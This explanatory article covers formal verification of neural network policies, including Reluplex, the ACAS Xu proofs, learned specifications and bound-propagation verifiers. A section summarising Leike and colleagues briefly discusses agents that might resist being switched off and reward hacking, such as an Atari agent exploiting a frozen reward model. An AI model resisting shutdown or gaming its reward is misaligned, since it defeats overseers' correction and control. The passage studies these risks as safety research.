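# Formal verification of trained neural network policies against learned specifications

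## What does it mean to verify a trained policy, and what is a learned specification?

Formal verification of a neural network means using an algorithm to prove that the network satisfies a stated property on every input in some set, or to find an input on which it fails. The approach comes from formal methods, an older field in which people write mathematical requirements for circuits and programs and then try to prove that the requirements are met. Chip designers routinely use tools from this field. Since about 2017, when a solver called Reluplex appeared, researchers have applied the approach to trained networks, including ones that control robots and aircraft systems.

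Verification becomes difficult when nobody can write down the required property and a second trained model has to supply it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this possibility and the problems it might cause.

### A robot, its policy and its reward

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) worked with the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting anything. Its controller is a neural network with nine inputs. Seven are lidar readings, which give the distance to the nearest object in seven directions, and the other two are the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and three outputs, for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest output. This network is the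 robot's policy, the function that maps an agent's observations to its actions.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns such a policy by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. A training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total reward. The rule that sets the rewards is called the reward function. In the formula Amir and colleagues wrote, the robot received three times the distance it had moved closer to the target at each step, minus 0.001, with a final +1 for arriving or −1 for a collision. The formula penalizes collisions but does not forbid them, so a policy with a high average reward may still drive the robot into a wall in some situation that seldom came up in training.

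For many tasks no one knows how to write such a formula. Imagine that the robot works in a hospital corridor and should also avoid startling the patients. People who watch two recordings can often tell which shows the better behaviour, even if they could not state a rule for it. Developers can collect these judgements, train a second network to predict them, and then train the policy on that network's scores. The second network is a reward model. Comparisons are only one kind of feedback that can go into it; Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also list demonstrations and goals. (They use the term more loosely, for hand-written reward functions too.)

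### The system, the environment and the property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) sets out three inputs to any formal verification: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that S should satisfy when it operates in E. For the robot, S is the policy network, E describes the arena and how the robot's position changes when it drives or turns, and Φ might be that the robot never touches an obstacle. The verifier is an algorithm that takes these inputs and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with an execution that violates Φ, and some tools provide a proof with a "yes".

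E is often hard to supply. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that anyone could even list all the variables that matter. Much of the work on neural networks therefore leaves E out and examines a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and consider it the most mature class of tools for such policies. The claim to prove then has a simple form:

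**for all x in X, f(x) is in Y**

In this formula, f is the policy network, X is a set of inputs, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Together, X and Y form the specification, a precise statement of what the network must do.

For the robot, X can contain every combination of sensor readings in which the front lidar registers an obstacle so close that a step forward would hit it, the other sensors register room to turn, and the target is still some way off. Y contains the outputs for which a turn beats driving on:

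max(y_left, y_right) > y_forward

Amir and colleagues checked a property of this kind. Marzari and colleagues use nearly the same example with a smaller X, which contains one reading with an obstacle ahead and all readings within a fixed amount of sensor noise of it. A proof for the smaller set covers only that situation and very similar ones, so the choice of X matters as much as the choice of Y.

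Neither proof covers where the robot is after fifty steps. Each action changes the next observation, so a claim about fifty steps is about the policy and its environment together, which engineers call the closed loop. To check such a claim, the verifier needs E again.

### Counterexamples, soundness and completeness

The claim is false if even one x in X has f(x) outside Y. Such an input is called a counterexample. Amir and colleagues give the example of a toy network with two inputs and the property that its output always stays below 7. The input (0, 2) produces an output of 22, so the property is false. Many verifiers search for a counterexample and prove the claim by showing that none exists. These tools therefore take the specification in negated form, as a description of the bad outputs, and a result of "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

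A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) also requires that a complete verifier never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real. A verifier that is sound, complete in this stricter sense, and certain to finish always gives the right answer.

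Some tools give up completeness for speed. They compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on X, but may also contain outputs it cannot produce. If the set lies inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the network may violate the property, or the estimate may just be too loose. For example, if the robot's forward output on X always stays at least 0.1 below the larger of the two turning outputs, but the estimate allows it to be 0.3 above, the policy satisfies the specification but the tool cannot prove it.

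A claim that a network violates a specification is much easier to check than a claim that it satisfies one. Anyone can run the network on the proposed counterexample and look at the output, whereas no single run can confirm that counterexamples do not exist. The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. In 2026 a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer carried a 150-point penalty.

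### How a proof differs from a test

Developers usually judge a policy by running it many times, but these runs can never cover all of X. If each of the robot's nine inputs could take only 100 values, there would be 10^18 combinations, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need more than thirty years. Real distances also vary continuously, so even that grid would leave gaps.

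The Turtlebot experiments illustrate how much ordinary testing can miss. Amir and colleagues trained policies with three standard algorithms and kept 780 that succeeded at least 96% of the time during training. They then used Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, to check each policy for three kinds of collision, with the obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. Of the 780 policies, 752 failed at least one check. Most checks took seconds, and the team confirmed on the physical robot that policies that had failed verification did misbehave.

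These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A success rate reflects how often a policy fails in the situations it encounters, while the verifier searches for a single failure anywhere in X, even one the robot would rarely encounter. A counterexample therefore shows that a flaw exists, but not how much it matters in use.

A gradient attack is a smarter test than running the robot and waiting for a violation. It starts from some input and follows the slope of the network's outputs towards a violation. Across the 2,340 collision checks, gradient attacks found 1,421 violations, a third fewer than the 2,126 the verifier found. The attacks are fast and scale to very large networks, but when one finds nothing, we can't tell whether the policy is safe or the search was poor. Only the verifier could establish that the remaining 28 policies were free of all three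 kinds of collision.

### Specifications that come from a trained model

Everything so far assumes that somebody can write X and Y down. For the Turtlebot, this took bounds on a few distances. Tasks that use camera images are harder to specify. Seshia, Desai and colleagues argue in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that when a network performs a task that mimics human perception, the task is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to specify formally.

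Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, take the case of a self-driving car that must slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. To state this as a constraint on pixels, one would have to capture the shape, position and orientation of every possible stop sign. Anyone who could do that could program a detector directly and would not need machine learning. Their solution is to train a second network, g, to detect stop signs, and to write the property as:

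if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

This is a learned specification, one that a trained model supplies in whole or in part. In the earlier notation, X becomes the set of images on which g outputs "yes". Existing verifiers can handle this because g, like f, is a fixed mathematical function, and Xie and colleagues built their prototype on one of them, Marabou. They advise developers to train g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also imagine that regulators might one day issue reference networks for use in such specifications.

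A trained model can also define which outputs are acceptable. For instance, a developer with a reward model r could require that r(x, f(x)) stay above some threshold for every x in X. Using a reward function as a specification is natural because, as Seshia, Desai and colleagues observe, designers of reinforcement-learning systems have traditionally specified what they want through reward functions.

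### The argument of Leike and colleagues

Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, came to learned specifications from a different problem. They wanted to know how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, which they call the agent alignment problem. They proposed training a reward model on the user's feedback while training an agent to maximise that model's scores. Late in the paper, they consider five ways people could come to trust such an agent: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. They give formal verification two short paragraphs.

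By 2018, verifiers had progressed from networks of the size used for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to networks with over a million parameters. Leike and colleagues took this as a sign that it might soon be possible to verify reinforcement-learning models of practical size.

If verification did scale, developers could try to check both policies and reward functions against a high-level specification. Ideally, this specification would cover off-switches and side effects, among other things. An agent may have an incentive to prevent people from turning it off, or to turn itself off. It may also have no incentive to limit effects unrelated to its main objective, even irreversible ones.

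These concepts are much fuzzier than a bound on a lidar reading, and the argument here depends on the first of the paper's two assumptions: "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Leike and colleagues support it by noting that most humans learn what other people want, and that machine learning has captured other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it had enough labelled data. They add that some intentions may have no crisp formalisation, in which case learning would be the only way to specify them. If the assumption holds, a separately trained model can provide the specification, so nobody has to write it by hand.

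It follows, in their account, that a formal proof of correctness is only as useful as the learned specification is accurate. They also warn that training networks to be easier to verify, which developers may want to do because verification is difficult, invites degenerate solutions. These are policies that satisfy the specification as checked but miss its purpose by exploiting loopholes in the learned model. If the robot's specification came from an obstacle detector that failed to detect glass doors, a policy could pass the check and still drive into them.

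Leike and colleagues compare this danger to reward hacking, in which an agent collects more reward than its designers intended by exploiting flaws in the process that determines the reward. They reproduce an example from Atari games in which experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. During training, the agent's performance according to the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. They suggest that the techniques that had worked against reward hacking could also work for specifications, and they name one, which is to learn the specification online. The user gives feedback while the policy trains, and so can correct a loophole once the policy has begun to exploit it.

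## How does Reluplex decide whether a network can violate a property?

Reluplex is an exact verifier, which means that, given enough time, it never has to return "unknown". Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) designed it for networks whose only nonlinear part is the ReLU, the function max(0, x). The name stands for "ReLU with Simplex". The simplex method is a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities.

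### Why the number of cases explodes

Each hidden node in such a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. If the total is positive, the node passes it on unchanged and counts as active. If it is negative, the node outputs 0 and counts as inactive.

If we knew in advance which nodes would be active, we would know whether each ReLU copies its input or outputs zero, and the whole network would reduce to a single linear function. We could then check whether any allowed input gives a bad output by solving a linear program, which computers can do quickly even with thousands of variables.

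But the pattern of active nodes depends on the input. A network with n ReLU nodes has 2^n possible patterns, and a violation could occur in any of them. The Turtlebot's 32 hidden nodes allow about 4.3 billion patterns, and 300 nodes allow about 2 × 10^90. Many of these patterns never occur for any input in X, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

Probably no algorithm can avoid this explosion on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that whenever a violation exists, there is evidence of it that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly for decades. Katz and colleagues published a proof that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in it.

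The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute each part of the puzzle:

- **not a** is 1 − a
- **a or b or c** is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- **all m clauses hold** if the clause outputs add up to m

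The "or" expression equals 1 if any of its three inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A verifier that determines whether the final sum can reach m therefore also solves the puzzle.

A network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, its negation is also ½, so each clause adds up to 1½ and counts as true, even in a puzzle with no solution. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it allows every number between 0 and 1. They proposed a replacement that computes ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½, which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The query requires this result to be zero for every variable.

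Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of active ReLU nodes as evidence that a network can violate a property. Given the right pattern, anyone can confirm the violation by solving one linear program. They also proved that the problem has the same worst-case complexity even for networks with only one hidden layer and one output. For any fixed limit on the number of ReLU nodes, however, it can be solved in polynomial time.

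These results describe the worst case. Programs that solve logic problems of this kind can often handle very large ones, because they don't have to check most of the cases separately. Katz and colleagues hoped the same would be true of ReLUs.

### Repairing one violation at a time

The paper's running example is a network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y. Reluplex represents each ReLU node by a pair of variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. The network then consists of three linear equations and two ReLU relations:

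b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂

f₁ = max(0, b₁), f₂ = max(0, b₂)

When x is positive, the first node copies it and the second outputs 0, so y = x. (Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input. With these equations a negative x gives −x instead, but their query only allows inputs from 0 to 1.)

The simplex method handles the linear part. It gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound, and divides the variables into "basic" and "nonbasic" ones, with an equation expressing each basic variable in terms of the nonbasic ones. In an update, the algorithm changes a nonbasic variable and recalculates the basic ones that depend on it. It cannot directly change a basic variable that is out of bounds, so it first pivots, rearranging an equation so that this variable trades places with a nonbasic one that can change in the needed direction without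 leaving its own bounds. The algorithm has a solution to the linear constraints once every variable is within its bounds. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no nonbasic variable can change in the direction needed to correct it, there is no solution.

Reluplex also allows temporary errors in the ReLUs. It lets f differ from max(0, b), then repairs the pair by changing one of the two values. A repair may push another variable out of bounds, and a later step has to correct that.

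In the paper's example, the query is whether an input in [0, 1] can give an output in [0.5, 1]. Reluplex starts all the variables at zero. For each equation, it keeps an extra variable that measures the difference between the two sides and must end at zero, so it can treat a broken equation as a bound violation.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
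| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, then f₁ to match | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The answer is yes, because x = 0.5 produces an output of at least 0.5. If the property forbade such outputs, this input would be a counterexample. Reluplex found it without considering the ReLU's active and inactive cases separately.

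If the query instead requires an output in [1.5, 2], it has no solution. Reluplex can show this by bound tightening, which derives narrower bounds for one variable from the bounds of the others. Since x lies in [0, 1], so does b₁, which means that the first node's inactive case can be ignored and f₁ is at most 1. Since b₂ lies in [−1, 0], the second node always outputs 0. The sum y = f₁ + f₂ is therefore at most 1, which is below the required lower bound of 1.5, so no solution exists.

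Bound tightening is not always enough. If x can be anywhere in [−1, 1], both b₁ and b₂ range over [−1, 1], and f₁ and f₂ can each be as high as 1. Taken separately, these bounds allow an output of 2, although f₁ and f₂ can never both be 1. Reluplex then has to split on the sign of b₁. If b₁ ≤ 0, then f₁ = 0, x ≤ 0, and y ≤ 1. If b₁ ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0, f₂ = 0, and y ≤ 1. Both cases contradict the query. Reluplex needs only one split here, instead of checking all four activation patterns, because fixing the first node also fixes the second.

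The program splits on a ReLU only after trying five times to repair the ReLU's pair of variables. Katz and colleagues often found that once it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled all the rest. When a contradiction appears, the program traces which split caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits is the cause, the program can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

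In the worst case, the algorithm splits on every ReLU, and each remaining problem is an ordinary linear program. It therefore always finishes, which allowed Katz and colleagues to prove it sound and complete. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations if the error was above one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

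### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

The main test of Reluplex was on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

These networks are policies that learned from a table of scores rather than by trial and error. Engineers had first filled the table using dynamic programming, which calculates the best action in every state from a model of how the aircraft move. Even a reduced version of the table took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how they trained networks to reproduce the scores, with a larger penalty for errors that could change which advisory is ranked best. The networks need less than 3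 megabytes. The table also gave the developers a reference answer for a vast number of situations, which developers of reinforcement-learning policies usually lack.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network in the prototype that Katz and colleagues verified has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each output is the score of an advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

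The split into 45 networks was meant to save computing time on board. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that it also made verification easier because each network is small. The paper adds that the solver generally performed better on networks with many narrow layers than on those with a few wide ones.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, all written by hand. The times below are totals over the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

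| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear" score stays below a threshold | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear" is never the worst advisory | proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. No "clear" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching | proved on 42 | 7.8 |
| 4. No "clear" if it is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | proved on 42 | 3.5 |
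| 5. Strong right if it is near and approaching from the left | proved on 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. "Clear" if it is sufficiently far away | proved on 1 | 50.1 |
| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | timed out on 1 | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation and a previous weak left, only "clear" or weak left | refuted on 1 | 11.1 |
| 9. Strong left for a nearby intruder, even after a weak right | proved on 1 | 27.7 |
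| 10. "Clear" for a far-away intruder | proved on 1 | 5.5 |

In total, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 queries in about ten days of computing. It always examined far fewer than 2^300 cases. On the first property, it made about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47.

The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on nearly every network, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away. The specification was therefore at fault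 for property 2, although people had written it by hand and it contained only a few numbers.

The plain-language versions also sound broader than what Reluplex proved. In property 3, "directly ahead" means between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying fast, so the proof does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. None of these proofs shows that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision, since each concerns one advisory at one moment.

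The size of the input set strongly affects running time. In a separate experiment, Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to single inputs could alter the advisory. For one input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 made no difference, but about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Reluplex timed out on Property 7, which allows every direction and heading and almost every distance.

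General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, each in about a second. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, however, so the comparison doesn't test how well the programs prove that no solution exists.

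### What later tools changed

Gurobi took part in that comparison through a **mixed-integer encoding**, which leaves the search to an existing optimiser. Each ReLU gets a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value the node can take. One common form of the encoding is:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ M·z, f ≤ b + M·(1 − z)

If z = 1, these inequalities force f = b, and if z = 0, they force f = 0. In the 2017 tests, Gurobi was fast when it could avoid case splits but otherwise timed out, partly because a very large M leaves the inequalities very loose until the optimiser has fixed z. Liu and colleagues list NSVerify and MIPVerify among the verifiers built on such encodings. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner of the 2026 competition uses this approach for smaller networks, after calculating tight bounds for each node.

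**Marabou** began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that, by default, tries to reduce the total violation of all the ReLU relations to zero, instead of repairing ReLU pairs one by one as Reluplex does. When it has to split, it picks the ReLU with the most influence on that total. It also carries bounds through the network layer by layer at each stage of the search. On 745 queries, version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263.

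Marabou 2.0 can also output a proof that a separate program can check. For each case, the proof records a combination of the equations that contradicts the bounds. In the impossible query above, with x in [0, 1], the equations combine to y − x = 0, but the bounds require y − x to be at least 0.5. Marabou produced such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduced NeuralSAT, a solver that records rules it learns during the search. For example, if it finds that node 3 cannot be active while node 7 is inactive, it records this as a learned clause and skips that combination in the rest of the search. Solvers for logic puzzles have used this technique since the 1990s, but Duong and colleagues argue that Reluplex's method of splitting gave up its benefit. NeuralSAT also restarts when a search takes too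 long, choosing a different order of splits but keeping the learned clauses. On 60 difficult image-classification queries, restarting allowed it to prove 20 more properties, an increase of 53%. To discard cases early, it uses a relaxation, an easier problem that allows more behaviours than the network has.

The same experiments show that verifiers had become faster. Duong and colleagues ran several tools on all ten ACAS Xu properties, 186 queries in total, with a limit of 15 minutes per query. NeuralSAT settled 184, and a verifier called nnenum settled all of them, including the property on which Reluplex had timed out. The speedup came partly from a 64-core computer and partly from dividing X into smaller regions, which works well when a network has only five inputs.

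*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) added clause learning to Marabou by connecting it to an established logic solver. Whenever Marabou proves a case impossible, PICID traces the proof back to the splits it depended on and turns them into a learned clause. Clauses built from fewer splits are more useful because they rule out more of the remaining search.

The original Reluplex program does not handle convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small grids of weights across them. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) works around this by running Reluplex only on the final, fully connected layers. The tool passes an image through the earlier layers, stores the resulting features, and uses Reluplex to check whether small changes to those features could alter the classification. If Reluplex finds such a change, the tool works backwards through the earlier layers to construct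 an image that would produce the changed features, and discards the result if no such image exists.

In a test on handwritten digits, one image of a 6 kept its label when its features changed by up to 0.2, but could be labeled a 5 when they changed by up to 0.3. The method is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out, because a proof covers only feature changes within the tested limit. A small change to the image may change the features by more than that limit, so the proof does not cover all small changes to the image. NeuralSAT avoids this problem by encoding the convolutional layers along with the rest of the network.

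## How do dual and bound-propagation verifiers handle larger networks?

Exact verifiers become slow on large networks because every ReLU can add another split. Dual and bound-propagation verifiers scale better because they start with a faster calculation, an upper bound on how badly the network could violate the property. They split the problem into cases only if this bound is too loose to settle whether the property holds. Because the bound comes from a relaxation, it can overstate the worst case but never understate it.

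### Looking for the largest violation

A verifier can turn most properties into a single number, the violation, which is below zero when the outputs are acceptable and above zero when they are not. For the Turtlebot, which has to turn when an obstacle is straight ahead, the violation is:

y_forward − max(y_left, y_right)

A tool can add this formula to the network as extra layers, so that the network outputs the violation directly (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, 2021). The tool must then determine how large this output can get when the input is in X.

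Finding the exact maximum is as hard as the problem Reluplex solves. An upper bound on the maximum is easier to find, and if that bound is below zero, the property holds. If it is above zero, the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be too loose.

A tiny network is enough to show where this looseness comes from. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two identical hidden nodes, and an output equal to their difference:

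p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x), y = p − q

The output is always 0. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y ≤ 0.25.

The simplest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which calculates a range for each node from the ranges of the nodes before it. Here p and q both lie in [0, 1], so the calculated upper bound on y is 1, at p = 1 and q = 0. No input produces this combination, because p = 1 requires x = 1 and q = 0 requires x ≤ 0. Interval arithmetic still allows it because it treats p and q as independent, even though both depend on x.

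A linear relaxation keeps some of that connection. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of the ReLU is a line with a bend at zero. The relaxation replaces the bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it. The output a can then be any value that satisfies:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the top edge of the triangle is (x + 1)/2. This gives p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and q ≥ max(0, x). The difference between these limits is largest at x = 0, where it is 0.5, which is better than 1 but still above 0.25.

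If l and u are both positive or both negative, the ReLU has no bend within its range and the relaxation is exact. Researchers call such a node stable, and a node whose range includes both signs unstable. Splitting the input at x = 0 makes both nodes stable. For x in [0, 1], both nodes copy the input, so y = x − x = 0. For x in [−1, 0], both output 0, so y is again 0 and the single split proves the property.

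### The dual method

A verifier can write the linear relaxation of a whole network as a linear program with variables for every node. Standard solvers are too slow for large networks, particularly if the verifier has to solve many such programs. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to get the same kind of bound without a standard solver.

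They treat the network as a list of equations. Let a₀ be the input. Layer k computes weighted sums zₖ, using weights Wₖ and constants bₖ, and then applies an activation function h:

zₖ = Wₖaₖ + bₖ

aₖ₊₁ = h(zₖ)

The violation is a weighted sum of the final layer's values plus a constant, and the task is to maximise it while keeping a₀ in X and obeying every equation. The equations make this difficult because they tie each layer to the next. The dual method drops them and adds two kinds of terms to the quantity it maximises:

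μₖ · (zₖ − Wₖaₖ − bₖ) and λₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − h(zₖ))

The multipliers μₖ and λₖ contain one number for each node, and the verifier can set these numbers to any value. The variables zₖ and aₖ no longer have to be consistent with each other, but each must stay within a range that the verifier has computed in advance, for instance with interval arithmetic.

Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, a result known as weak duality. When the values come from running the network on an input, both brackets are zero, so the added terms vanish and the sum equals the true violation. The maximisation includes all of these runs, along with many combinations of values that no input could produce, so its result can't be lower than the largest violation.

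The new problem is easy because it falls apart into pieces with one variable each:

- **A hidden value in aₖ** appears only multiplied by a fixed number, so its best setting is the top of its range if that number is positive and the bottom if it is negative.
- **A weighted sum in zₖ** contributes μz − λh(z). For a ReLU, the maximum is at one end of the range or at zero, so the verifier has at most three values to check.
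- **The input** contributes a linear function, which is easy to maximise over a box. Dvijotham and colleagues also handle less ordinary input sets, such as one in which at most k of the inputs may change.

Adding up the maxima gives the bound, and the verifier searches for the multipliers that make it lowest. The bound is a convex function of the multipliers, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. The verifier can use subgradient descent and stop after any step, because every step gives a valid bound.

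In the small example, let s and t be the inputs to the two ReLUs, so that s = x and t = x. Two multipliers are enough, and the verifier maximises:

ReLU(s) − ReLU(t) + μₛ(s − x) + μₜ(t − x)

The part with s is ReLU(s) + μₛs, the part with t is −ReLU(t) + μₜt, and the part with x is −(μₛ + μₜ)x. All three variables range over [−1, 1].

| μₛ | μₜ | Maximum of s part | Maximum of t part | Maximum of x part | Bound on y |
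|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With both multipliers at zero, the result is the same as with interval arithmetic. If the property were y ≤ 0.8, the verifier could stop at the second row. The best multipliers give 0.5, the same as the triangles gave. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the two methods' best bounds always match for ReLU networks, because their dual problem is equivalent to the dual of the linear program with triangles that Ruediger Ehlers described in 2017.

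For ReLU networks, the method's advantage is speed rather than a tighter bound. It also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which solvers like Reluplex can't easily handle. On image classifiers with smooth activations, its bounds nearly matched the best attacks as long as no pixel changed by more than about two brightness levels. Another test examined how far a classifier's sum for two handwritten digits could be from the true sum if an attacker could divide a fixed amount of change between the two images.

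Later work made the search for multipliers faster. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) cuts the network into larger blocks, each containing one layer of triangles and the weighted sums that follow it. Neighbouring blocks have separate copies of the values they share, and a multiplier penalises any difference between the copies. This leaves fewer multipliers to adjust. The final bound is the same as that of Dvijotham and colleagues, but for ReLU networks Bunel and colleagues proved that theirs is always at least as tight when the shared multipliers have the same values, which matters when a verifier stops early. The calculations resemble ordinary passes through a neural network, so they run well on graphics processors (GPUs), and a single GPU could solve several hundred linear programs at once.

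### Bounds from one backward pass

The search for multipliers still takes many steps. Wong and Kolter (2017) skipped most of them in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They used the standard dual of the same linear program, which restricts the multipliers, and found that they could compute permitted ones by running a slightly modified copy of the network backwards. This backward pass is almost the same as backpropagation, which training uses to work out how to adjust the weights.

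Only one free number remains for each unstable ReLU, a slope α between 0 and 1. Every choice gives a valid bound, so Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l) without searching for the best value. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that this search would not be a convex problem in Wong and Kolter's form, whereas their own search is. But Wong and Kolter wanted a bound they could compute quickly enough to recalculate repeatedly while training a network.

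CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), uses a similar calculation, called bound propagation, that is easier to follow without duality. It bounds each activation function between two straight lines, then works backwards from the output, replacing each node with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the node's weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. When it reaches the input, it has a single linear function of x that bounds the network's output from above, and a short formula gives that function's maximum over a box.

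In the small example, p has weight +1, so CROWN uses its upper line, (x + 1)/2. The weight of q is −1, so CROWN uses a lower line, αx. This gives:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x

On [−1, 1], the right-hand side is at most 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. Wong and Kolter's choice here, α = 0.5, gives the best possible value, 0.5. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives a bound of 1, no better than interval arithmetic. In larger networks the best slope differs from node to node, and CROWN can choose each one separately. A later version, α-CROWN, tightens the bound by adjusting the slopes with gradient ascent.

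Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Some of that time is spent on the hidden layers, because the verifier needs l and u for every ReLU before it can draw the lines. It computes them by treating each hidden node as an output and running the same calculation on the layers before it. A loose range early in the network makes the triangles larger, which makes the ranges in later layers even looser.

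### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that better lines or better multipliers can tighten the bounds only up to a limit. A method that relaxes each activation function separately cannot give a tighter bound than the linear program with the best possible triangles. The dual of that program has the same optimum, as does the approach of Dvijotham and colleagues, which starts from the original equations. Wong and Kolter's method and CROWN get close to this optimum quickly. In the small example the limit is 0.5, so none of these methods can prove y ≤ 0.25 without a split.

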